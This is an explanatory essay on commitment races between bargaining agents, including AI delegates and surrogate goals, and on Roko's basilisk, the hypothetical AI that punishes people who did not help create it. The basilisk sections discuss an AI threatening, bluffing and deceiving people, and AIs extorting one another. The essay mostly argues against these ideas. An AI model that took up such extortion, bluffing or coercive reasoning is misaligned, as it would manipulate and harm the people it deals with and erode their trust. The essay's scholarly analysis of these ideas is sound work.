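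Such an agent might try to do better by finding out whether the other driver has committed, and driving straight only if they haven't. If 30% of others still commit, this policy is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, compared with 2.8 for committing blindly. But others may infer that the agent will back down when it meets a committed driver, which gives them a reason to commit. If the share who commit rises above 40%, the policy is worth less than 2.8, and the agent would have done better by committing blindly.

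Soto's argument centres on a trade-off. Letting its conduct depend on information about others helps an agent choose the best reply to them, but it also gives them a way to influence that conduct. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Even thinking about the other side's incentives gives the agent some information about what that side will do. So the agent has to decide early how much to think, based on beliefs it has hardly examined.

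Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents needn't fear information, because they can learn a fact and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says the earlier self must still decide which actions should depend on which facts, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. An agent that commits to its decisions early also locks in its early mistakes. It bets everything on one estimate and may do worse over time than a more adaptable agent, although an adaptable agent may lose a lot to bullies.

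The agent might instead ask what it would have committed to had it considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo finds it hard to say how much of the agent's present knowledge this imagined earlier self should have. If the earlier self knows that threats are common and that refusing them has bad consequences, it will choose to give in. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that look stupid in retrospect.

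DiGiovanni grants that a flexible kind of updatelessness would prevent careless commitments, such as insisting on one standard of fairness because the agent thought of no other. But it would not remove the reason to avoid responding to another agent's demands. When two updateless agents both avoid responding, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken.

### When predicting well is a disadvantage

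The worse predictor may have the advantage, because the agent that learns what the other will do is the one that adapts. Suppose Ann can predict Ben perfectly, and Ben can't predict Ann but knows she can predict him. Ben drives straight. Ann foresees this and swerves, so he gets 4 and she gets 1. If neither could predict the other, Ben would have to worry that Ann might go straight too.

In many games, the better predictor has an advantage. Gibbard describes ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana, in which both players jump and land on one foot. One player tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to land on a different foot. If two robots play it and each can read the other's program, they can't both predict each other in time, because one would then always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. The robot that reasons better wins. In Chicken,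 however, the same robot could lose, because it may find out that its opponent won't swerve and then swerve itself.

Ann could decide not to predict Ben, but she would have to do this before learning much about him, so she too would be committing in ignorance. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post on LessWrong, originally proposed that an AI can resist influence from distant agents by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method might stop slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster. One difficulty is that some agents may commit without understanding why committing works. Refusing to yield to them doesn't make them rarer, because they never considered whether anyone would yield.

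The worse predictor's advantage is also limited. Ben has to know, or happen to act as if he knew, that Ann can predict him and will swerve when she does. If he is wrong about either, Ann may drive straight too, and then he gets nothing.

### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only among agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed. He is suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power should do better. He recommends the same response as for unfair offers, which is to refuse with some probability. In this game of Chicken, Ann would go straight slightly more than a quarter of the time when she foresees that Ben has committed. Ben then expects slightly less than 4 × ¾ = 3, and he would have got 3 by being responsive. If he commits anyway, Ann averages about 0.75, only slightly less than the 1 she would have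 got by always swerving.

The policy removes Ben's reason to commit if he takes it into account. Soto points out that Ben could use the same method to enforce his own idea of fairness, by punishing Ann for having a different one. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently smart agents won't play a game in which the more elaborate punishment wins. Soto agrees that they might all refuse to play it, but asks why that is likely. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky says there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and that he is describing properties a solution should have. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, isn't sure a good solution exists.

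Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to handle commitments well, but he worries that AI systems at an early stage might pick up a cruder theory from their designers or surroundings. Dai adds that people often set a poor example, since governments often negotiate with terrorists and many people have given in to threats of hell.

Another proposal is to consider how a decision theory will influence others' choices before adopting it. An agent can give the best results to counterparts who meet its standard of fairness and ensure that nobody gains by demanding more. Yudkowsky suggested a way to do this that wastes less than a fight. Each side starts with the division it considers fair. If they disagree, each offers outcomes that are worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other, until their offers meet.

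In the grain case, Ann starts at 60 sacks for herself and 30 for Ben, and Ben starts at 45 each. They meet at slightly under 45 for Ann and slightly under 30 for Ben, and about 15 sacks go to waste. Ann can't gain by pretending that fairness entitles her to 70, because Ben would still let her have no more than 45, and he would get less.

Both sides have to agree to use this procedure, and DiGiovanni explains why one might refuse. Suppose a hostile AI is confident a friendly one will back down to avoid a damaging fight. If the hostile AI accepts a procedure that rules out such fights, the friendly one has less to fear and may demand more, so the hostile one declines. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but the hostile one would have to verify what the friendly one would have demanded without the procedure.

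### Making a clash less harmful

Agents who can't agree on who should give way may still be able to reduce the damage when neither does. Oesterheld and colleagues study surrogate goals for this purpose. Suppose Bob has an AI agent deal with Alice for him, and makes it care about a worthless token as much as about his $10,000. Alice can then threaten the token instead of the money. The agent should respond to both threats in the same way, so that Alice has no reason to avoid threatening the token, and Bob is no less protected if she threatens the money anyway.

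Suppose also that destroying the token costs Alice the same $500, and that the agent gives in to 60% of threats. Alice averages $400 per threat whether she threatens the money or the token. Bob loses an average of $4,600 if she threatens his money but $600 if she threatens the token, because he loses nothing of value when the agent refuses and she destroys the token. Unlike a policy of never giving in, the surrogate goal doesn't harm Alice, and nobody has to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But she must believe that the agent cares about the token. An acausal threatener would have to infer this without any contact, which may be harder than inferring that Bob cares about his money.

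A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) examines whether people who send representatives to play a game for them can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as before. They might rule out some strategies or alter what the representatives value. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on any estimate of how the representatives would have played. For example, two countries might instruct their delegates to replace a war over territory with a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

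*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other. In its main example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if the assistants choose the same slot. The first person likes slot 1 best and the second likes slot 2 best.

| What the assistants choose | First person gets | Second person gets |
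|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably choose its owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that always chooses the opposite one. Each person's best reply is then a program that always chooses their own favourite. If both submit such programs, one chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and both people get nothing.

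Now suppose that each person wraps the same stubborn program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it plays as the stubborn program would.
2. If so, it works out what the two stubborn programs would have done against each other.
3. If both sides propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it keeps to the original result.

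If both programs propose slot 3 whenever the stubborn programs would have chosen different slots, the two people meet at slot 3 and get 1 each, and neither has to accept the other's favourite slot.

The two sides must still agree on which improvement to make, and this could start another dispute. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Here the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each player can expect at least 1. Accepting this minimum doesn't weaken a player's position, because the player would get at least as much even from the other side's favourite efficient deal. Their method can't guarantee more than this minimum.

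The assumptions are demanding. Each program must be able to read the other exactly and recognize it as a renegotiation program. The players must be certain that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate, and they must prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. Later work has looked for further improvements of this kind. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how to infer that one game is better to play than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

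Making clashes less harmful may also encourage agents to adopt more stubborn policies. The definition of a safe Pareto improvement compares outcomes while holding the original programs fixed, so it doesn't account for people submitting more stubborn programs because they expect to renegotiate. Suppose that renegotiation turned every crash in the game of Chicken into a payoff of 1 for each driver. Committing would then be worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p and responding would be worth 3 − 2p, so committing would be better unless everyone else had already committed. If agents kept switching to the better policy, they would all end up committed and get 1 each, down from an average of 2 before. They would do better than before only if they could agree to replace each crash with something worth more than 2 to both drivers.

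## Does Roko's argument about a punishing AI work?

In a LessWrong post of 23 July 2010, Roko suggested that a future benevolent AI might punish people who understood how much the world needed it but did too little to help create it. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because the argument supposedly endangers anyone who hears it. Most LessWrong users who discussed the argument rejected it, though they disagree about why it fails.

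### The argument of July 2010

Roko wrote for people who donated money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many of them supported the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People there discussed the goal of having an AI follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress.

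The article *Roko's basilisk*, from RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, reproduces the main passage of the post. Roko worried that an AI with this goal might have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income. Its arrival might then be wonderful for people who had ignored the problem, and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

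1. A very powerful AI will one day exist.
2. It will want to have existed sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
3. It will reason acausally, so it may carry out a threat against people whose decisions it can no longer affect.
4. People who live before the AI can infer its policy.
5. The AI therefore gains by punishing those who understood this and did not help.

The conclusion also holds only if the threat makes people help more than they otherwise would. Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to punish those who had considered the argument, since they would be better at modelling its reasoning. He suggested a way to avoid punishment, based on the view that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give away any winnings. The donor would then win in some branch, which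 Roko thought might count as having done enough.

As Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Roko was arguing against building a punishing AI, though popular accounts often present his argument as a reason to serve one. When another user objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's door, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that would never lead an AI to punish people for doing too little about existential risk.

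### Would a benevolent AI torture people?

Roko's argument requires a very powerful AI, which many people accept will probably exist, and that AI must also be able to reach the people it wants to punish. Some of them may still be alive, but the AI would have to punish simulations of those who had died. According to RationalWiki's article, the data needed for an accurate simulation would no longer exist, and the threat wouldn't work on people who don't regard a simulated copy as themselves. They might still pity the copy, but pity is probably a weaker motive than fear for oneself.

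Roko's second premise gives the AI a humane reason to want an earlier start, but the same humane values would count against torture. Yudkowsky thinks there is roughly zero chance that a properly designed benevolent AI would torture people for not helping, and says that if he had expected a design to lead to this, he would have chosen another. Roko called such punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an AI that added up everyone's welfare might accept the suffering of a few to save many. Someone replying to Bensinger's post argued that if CEV did lead to such reasoning, there would be simpler ways to show the danger, because an AI willing to commit any atrocity for the greater good would be alarming even if it never threatened anyone.

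Later versions of the argument replace the benevolent AI with one that has some arbitrary goal, which would be better served if the AI had been created sooner or existed in more possible worlds. This avoids the conflict with humane values, but the argument no longer supports Roko's conclusion about CEV. People would also have even less reason to build this AI, since it would threaten them and do nothing for anyone else.

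### Does punishing people afterwards gain anything?

Yudkowsky's 2014 reply, quoted on LessWrong's wiki, begins with the most obvious objection, that an AI using CDT wouldn't carry out the punishment. By the time the AI exists, the people it threatened have already helped or not helped, so punishing them would use resources without changing the past.

Yudkowsky doesn't rely on this argument, because he rejects CDT. An agent that pays the driver after the rescue also gives something up when it can no longer affect what the driver did. Under the third premise, the AI reasons this way about threats as well as promises.

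An AI might not start out reasoning like this, but it could rewrite itself to do so. The LessWrong user Tailcalled doubts that this would help Roko's argument. He argues that agents with almost any goal may have reason to become capable of acausal deals, but only deals that begin after they decide to change. Soares and Fallenstein found the same limit for an agent using CDT. Such an agent binds itself for the sake of later predictions and ignores earlier ones. An AI that changed itself this way would have no interest in punishing the donors of 2010.

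*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the April 2026 post in which Tailcalled's comment appears, replies that the limit holds only if usefulness is defined in causal terms. It points out that agents do better in Newcomb's problem if they treat their decision as settling a prediction that someone has already made. That may be a reason to prefer an acausal theory, but it doesn't show that an AI would come to hold one. To carry out the punishment, the AI would also have to ignore an unusual amount of what it knows, because it would have to treat the date of its creation as something its policy could still influence. It would probably learn that date, and who helped build it, from the same records that taught it most other things.

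### Why bluffing is better

Even an AI that reasons acausally does best by not punishing people. Their belief that it will punish them leads them to help, and once they have acted on that belief, the AI can save resources by leaving them alone. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting when the other player cooperates, expecting cooperation in return.

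The AI's actual policy therefore matters only if people can tell a real threat from an empty one. Suppose one person's help is worth 1,000 times as much to the AI as the resources it would use to punish that person. Actually punishing people is then worthwhile if it makes each of them about a tenth of a percentage point more likely to help than a bluff would. That increase is so small that the resources required might not be enough to deter a vastly powerful AI. But if people believe the same thing about the AI whether or not it would carry out the threat, the increase is zero, and even the smallest punishment wastes resources.

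People's beliefs could depend on the AI's real policy only if they understood the AI extremely well. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Someone who reads Roko's post and imagines a punishing AI learns something about Roko's reasoning, but very little about an AI that nobody has built.

One commenter on Bensinger's post objected that an AI that prefers to bluff would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it wouldn't be an acausal reasoner. But one-boxing is the better choice only when the predictor can tell what the agent will do, and someone with only a vague idea of a future AI can't predict it that well.

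Another commenter saw a contradiction in saying that the AI could fool people about its intentions and also that people know its threat is empty. The reply was that the AI could deceive people once it existed, but people today have only a rough mental picture of it, which can't deceive them as a superintelligence could.

The April 2026 post argues that Yudkowsky asks for too much knowledge, because most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people. According to the post, the relevant reasoning is short enough for a human to follow, so a human and an AI might both go through it and reach the same answer. This is the post's best reply to Yudkowsky, because agents that share a piece of reasoning can have correlated decisions. But the AI could follow the human's reasoning that far and then think of something else, such as the advantage of bluffing. The post concedes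 that if an AI could soundly reject the argument on further thought, the human was mistaken to accept it. To rule this out, a person would have to know that none of the AI's further thoughts would change its mind, and Yudkowsky says nobody has that sort of knowledge.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he knew of other obstacles and was withholding them in case someone got around the ones he had described. The April 2026 author wonders whether he really has them. Arguments that nobody else can examine shouldn't count for either side, and the bluffing objection doesn't depend on them.

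### Would the threat bring more help?

Even if Roko's AI would punish people and they could know it, it would have chosen its targets badly, since many of them already give to the cause.

The threat could also turn people against the AI. If the threat led 20 of every 100 people who understood it to help the AI, and another 30 to work equally hard against the AI, the AI would probably arrive later than it would have without the threat. Roko himself joined the opposition. People who want to avoid a punishing AI can also agree not to build one, and building that particular kind of AI would take a lot of perverse coordination.

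In 2010, Yudkowsky argued that people should make beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought this was obviously the right equilibrium but admitted he couldn't yet prove it formally. The general argument for refusing is that threateners avoid targets who won't comply. This applies less well to an AI that sets a single policy for millions of people, because one person's refusal would hardly affect whether the policy benefits the AI. In that case, refusal protects people only if many of them reason alike or if the AI judges each of them separately.

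Yudkowsky also suggested that a friendly AI could undo whatever people had done under genuine blackmail, so that the blackmailer would gain nothing. This might work against a distant superintelligence that wants some project completed. It is harder to apply to Roko's AI, which wants to exist sooner, because nobody can undo that afterwards.

People don't always refuse ordinary blackmail, so some might give in to this kind too. But there is little sign that the argument has led people to help build an AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thinks people are too lazy for acausal blackmail to affect what they do. He had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely, but neither had got the idea from Roko.

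### Rival AIs and Pascal's mugging

Even someone willing to comply would have to know which AI to obey. Any AI that punishes people for not helping it could have a rival that punishes them for doing so. Roko's AI wants people to spend more on reducing existential risk. The April 2026 author considers a different AI and concludes that a rational person under its threat would speed up AI progress, and might even quit a job in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This second AI could easily punish a donor who did everything Roko's AI wanted.

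A commenter on Bensinger's post imagines the rival AIs competing for human support. One promises a reward for help and punishment for refusal, the next offers the same terms for a one-cent contribution, and another drops the punishment because people dislike it. Support should then go to the AI with the kindest terms. Someone replied that an AI could promise anything and break its word later, so the competition might favour liars. That seems right, and people who can't tell honest promises from lies have no more reason to believe the threats than the promises.

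The difficulty resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger claims to have magic powers and promises Pascal an enormous reward if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts. The usual objection is that Pascal should also consider a magician who punishes people for handing over their wallets. If he thinks such a magician is equally likely, the two possibilities cancel and he can keep his wallet.

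But ignorance about the two magicians doesn't make their probabilities exactly equal, and the same goes for rival AIs. Suppose a person would lose 1 unit by helping and a trillion units if punished. The person thinks there is a one in a billion chance of an AI that punishes those who don't help, and a 0.9 in a billion chance of an equally harsh one that punishes those who do. Refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 units, and helping has an expected loss of 901. On these figures the person should help, even though both threats are very unlikely.

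The April 2026 author argues that the imbalance is real because future AIs are far more plausible than magicians. People may build one on this planet within decades, and it seems natural to expect an AI to want to exist. This is a good reason to take powerful AI seriously, but a much weaker reason to think that any AI would punish people, or to predict what it would punish them for. If the person in the example raised the second estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 in a billion, the same calculation would favour refusing. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so the advice could reverse every time the person thought of another possible AI.

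The counter-reply therefore shows that the rival threats needn't cancel out, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to comply with a particular one. It also leaves the general puzzle unsolved, because decision theorists don't agree on how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Someone who gives in to Roko's AI on these grounds should be equally willing to hand their wallet to the mugger.

Another version of the argument replaces the future threat with the possibility that the reader is already in a simulation whose creator punishes those who refuse to comply. The reader would still have to work out which simulator to please. One reply is that anyone who believes such threats work should expect to be a target too, so the simulator may itself be trying to satisfy another simulator.

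### Is the question still open?

The April 2026 author notes that LessWrong users agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans but give many different reasons, none of which is a complete refutation. The author infers that the question is still open. The disagreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any one of the objections could be enough. If four independent objections each had an 80% chance of being decisive, the chance that none was would be about 0.16%. The objections aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be higher. The author thinks even a 0.1% chance would be too much to ignore when the torture is bad enough, which is the same reasoning as in Pascal's mugging.

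Roko also treats the number of people disturbed by the idea as evidence that the threat works. But an AI gains nothing from frightening people who don't then do what it wants. To answer the worry that punishment would take too many resources, Roko suggests that the AI could carry out its threat in only a few randomly chosen universes. That would take fewer resources, but it would also make punishment proportionally less likely, so people would have less to fear.

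Critch's idea of norms among civilizations might seem to protect us, but the author worries that superintelligences would leave humans out, much as humans leave out the animals they eat. They may, but people don't make acausal threats against cows, because a cow couldn't work out the threat and change its behaviour. An AI as far above us as we are above cows might treat us very badly, but it would have little reason to extort us.

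LessWrong readers voted Roko's post down. One of them replied that an outcome should dominate a decision only if it is both bad enough and likely enough. As a better test, he suggested writing a program that reasons its way into being blackmailed, then checking whether each step is rational. He also thought that a hostile AI would be more likely to kill people than to torture them, and that this danger has nothing to do with acausal reasoning.

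### How a rejected argument became famous

Roko wrote in his post that the idea had given someone at SIAI terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment in capital letters, telling Roko not to think about blackmail by superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for it. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion within four hours. He then banned the subject from LessWrong, and the ban lasted about five years.

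The ban made the argument famous. A few months after it began, an anonymous RationalWiki editor inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong users believed in the threat. LessWrong users couldn't discuss the argument on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on it for years. In 2014 *Slate* called Roko's argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and described LessWrong members as frightened by it. Bensinger answers that other users had quickly rejected Roko's main points. He also says the writers who describe the argument as a way to raise money never cite anyone who used it for that.

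Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He was shocked that Roko, believing the idea would get its readers tortured, had posted it on a public website. He was also afraid that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit to readers in finding out. He has since called deleting the post a huge mistake.

Some commenters on Bensinger's post thought this was too easy on LessWrong. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had written in 2010 that Roko's post potentially gave superintelligences more motive to do evil things, so he evidently took some version of the danger seriously. According to RationalWiki, some commenters on Roko's post also believed that reading it had put them at greater risk. The evidence supports a narrower claim than *Slate*'s. The argument upset a few readers and persuaded very few, and Yudkowsky worried about what someone might do with it.

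Some people still find the idea distressing. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that the moderators hear from a worried new user about once a month. More arguments seldom settle the worry, because the person thinks of another special case. Raemon suspects that anxiety often keeps people returning to the question, and recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist, who needn't understand acausal trade to help. He isn't sure what works best. He knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and they aren't worried about extortion.

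### When both sides are AIs

Yudkowsky's strongest objections rely on the fact that people can't model a superintelligence well enough to tell its real threats from its bluffs, so it gains nothing by carrying out a threat. Two advanced AIs might be able to model each other that well. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that AI agents with good enough knowledge of each other and a strong motive to cooperate might come to trust each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The same knowledge could let one of them verify that the other's threat was real.

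A commenter on Raemon's post agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but is "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI. An AI that shared human values could be threatened by another AI that it understood very well, so ignorance wouldn't protect it. It could refuse, but the other AI might have committed itself to ignoring refusals. The commenter thinks that fully understanding the problem depends on philosophical questions that humans probably won't answer soon without a superintelligence's help. If so, an AI might have to decide how to respond to such threats before its builders could tell whether it was deciding well.
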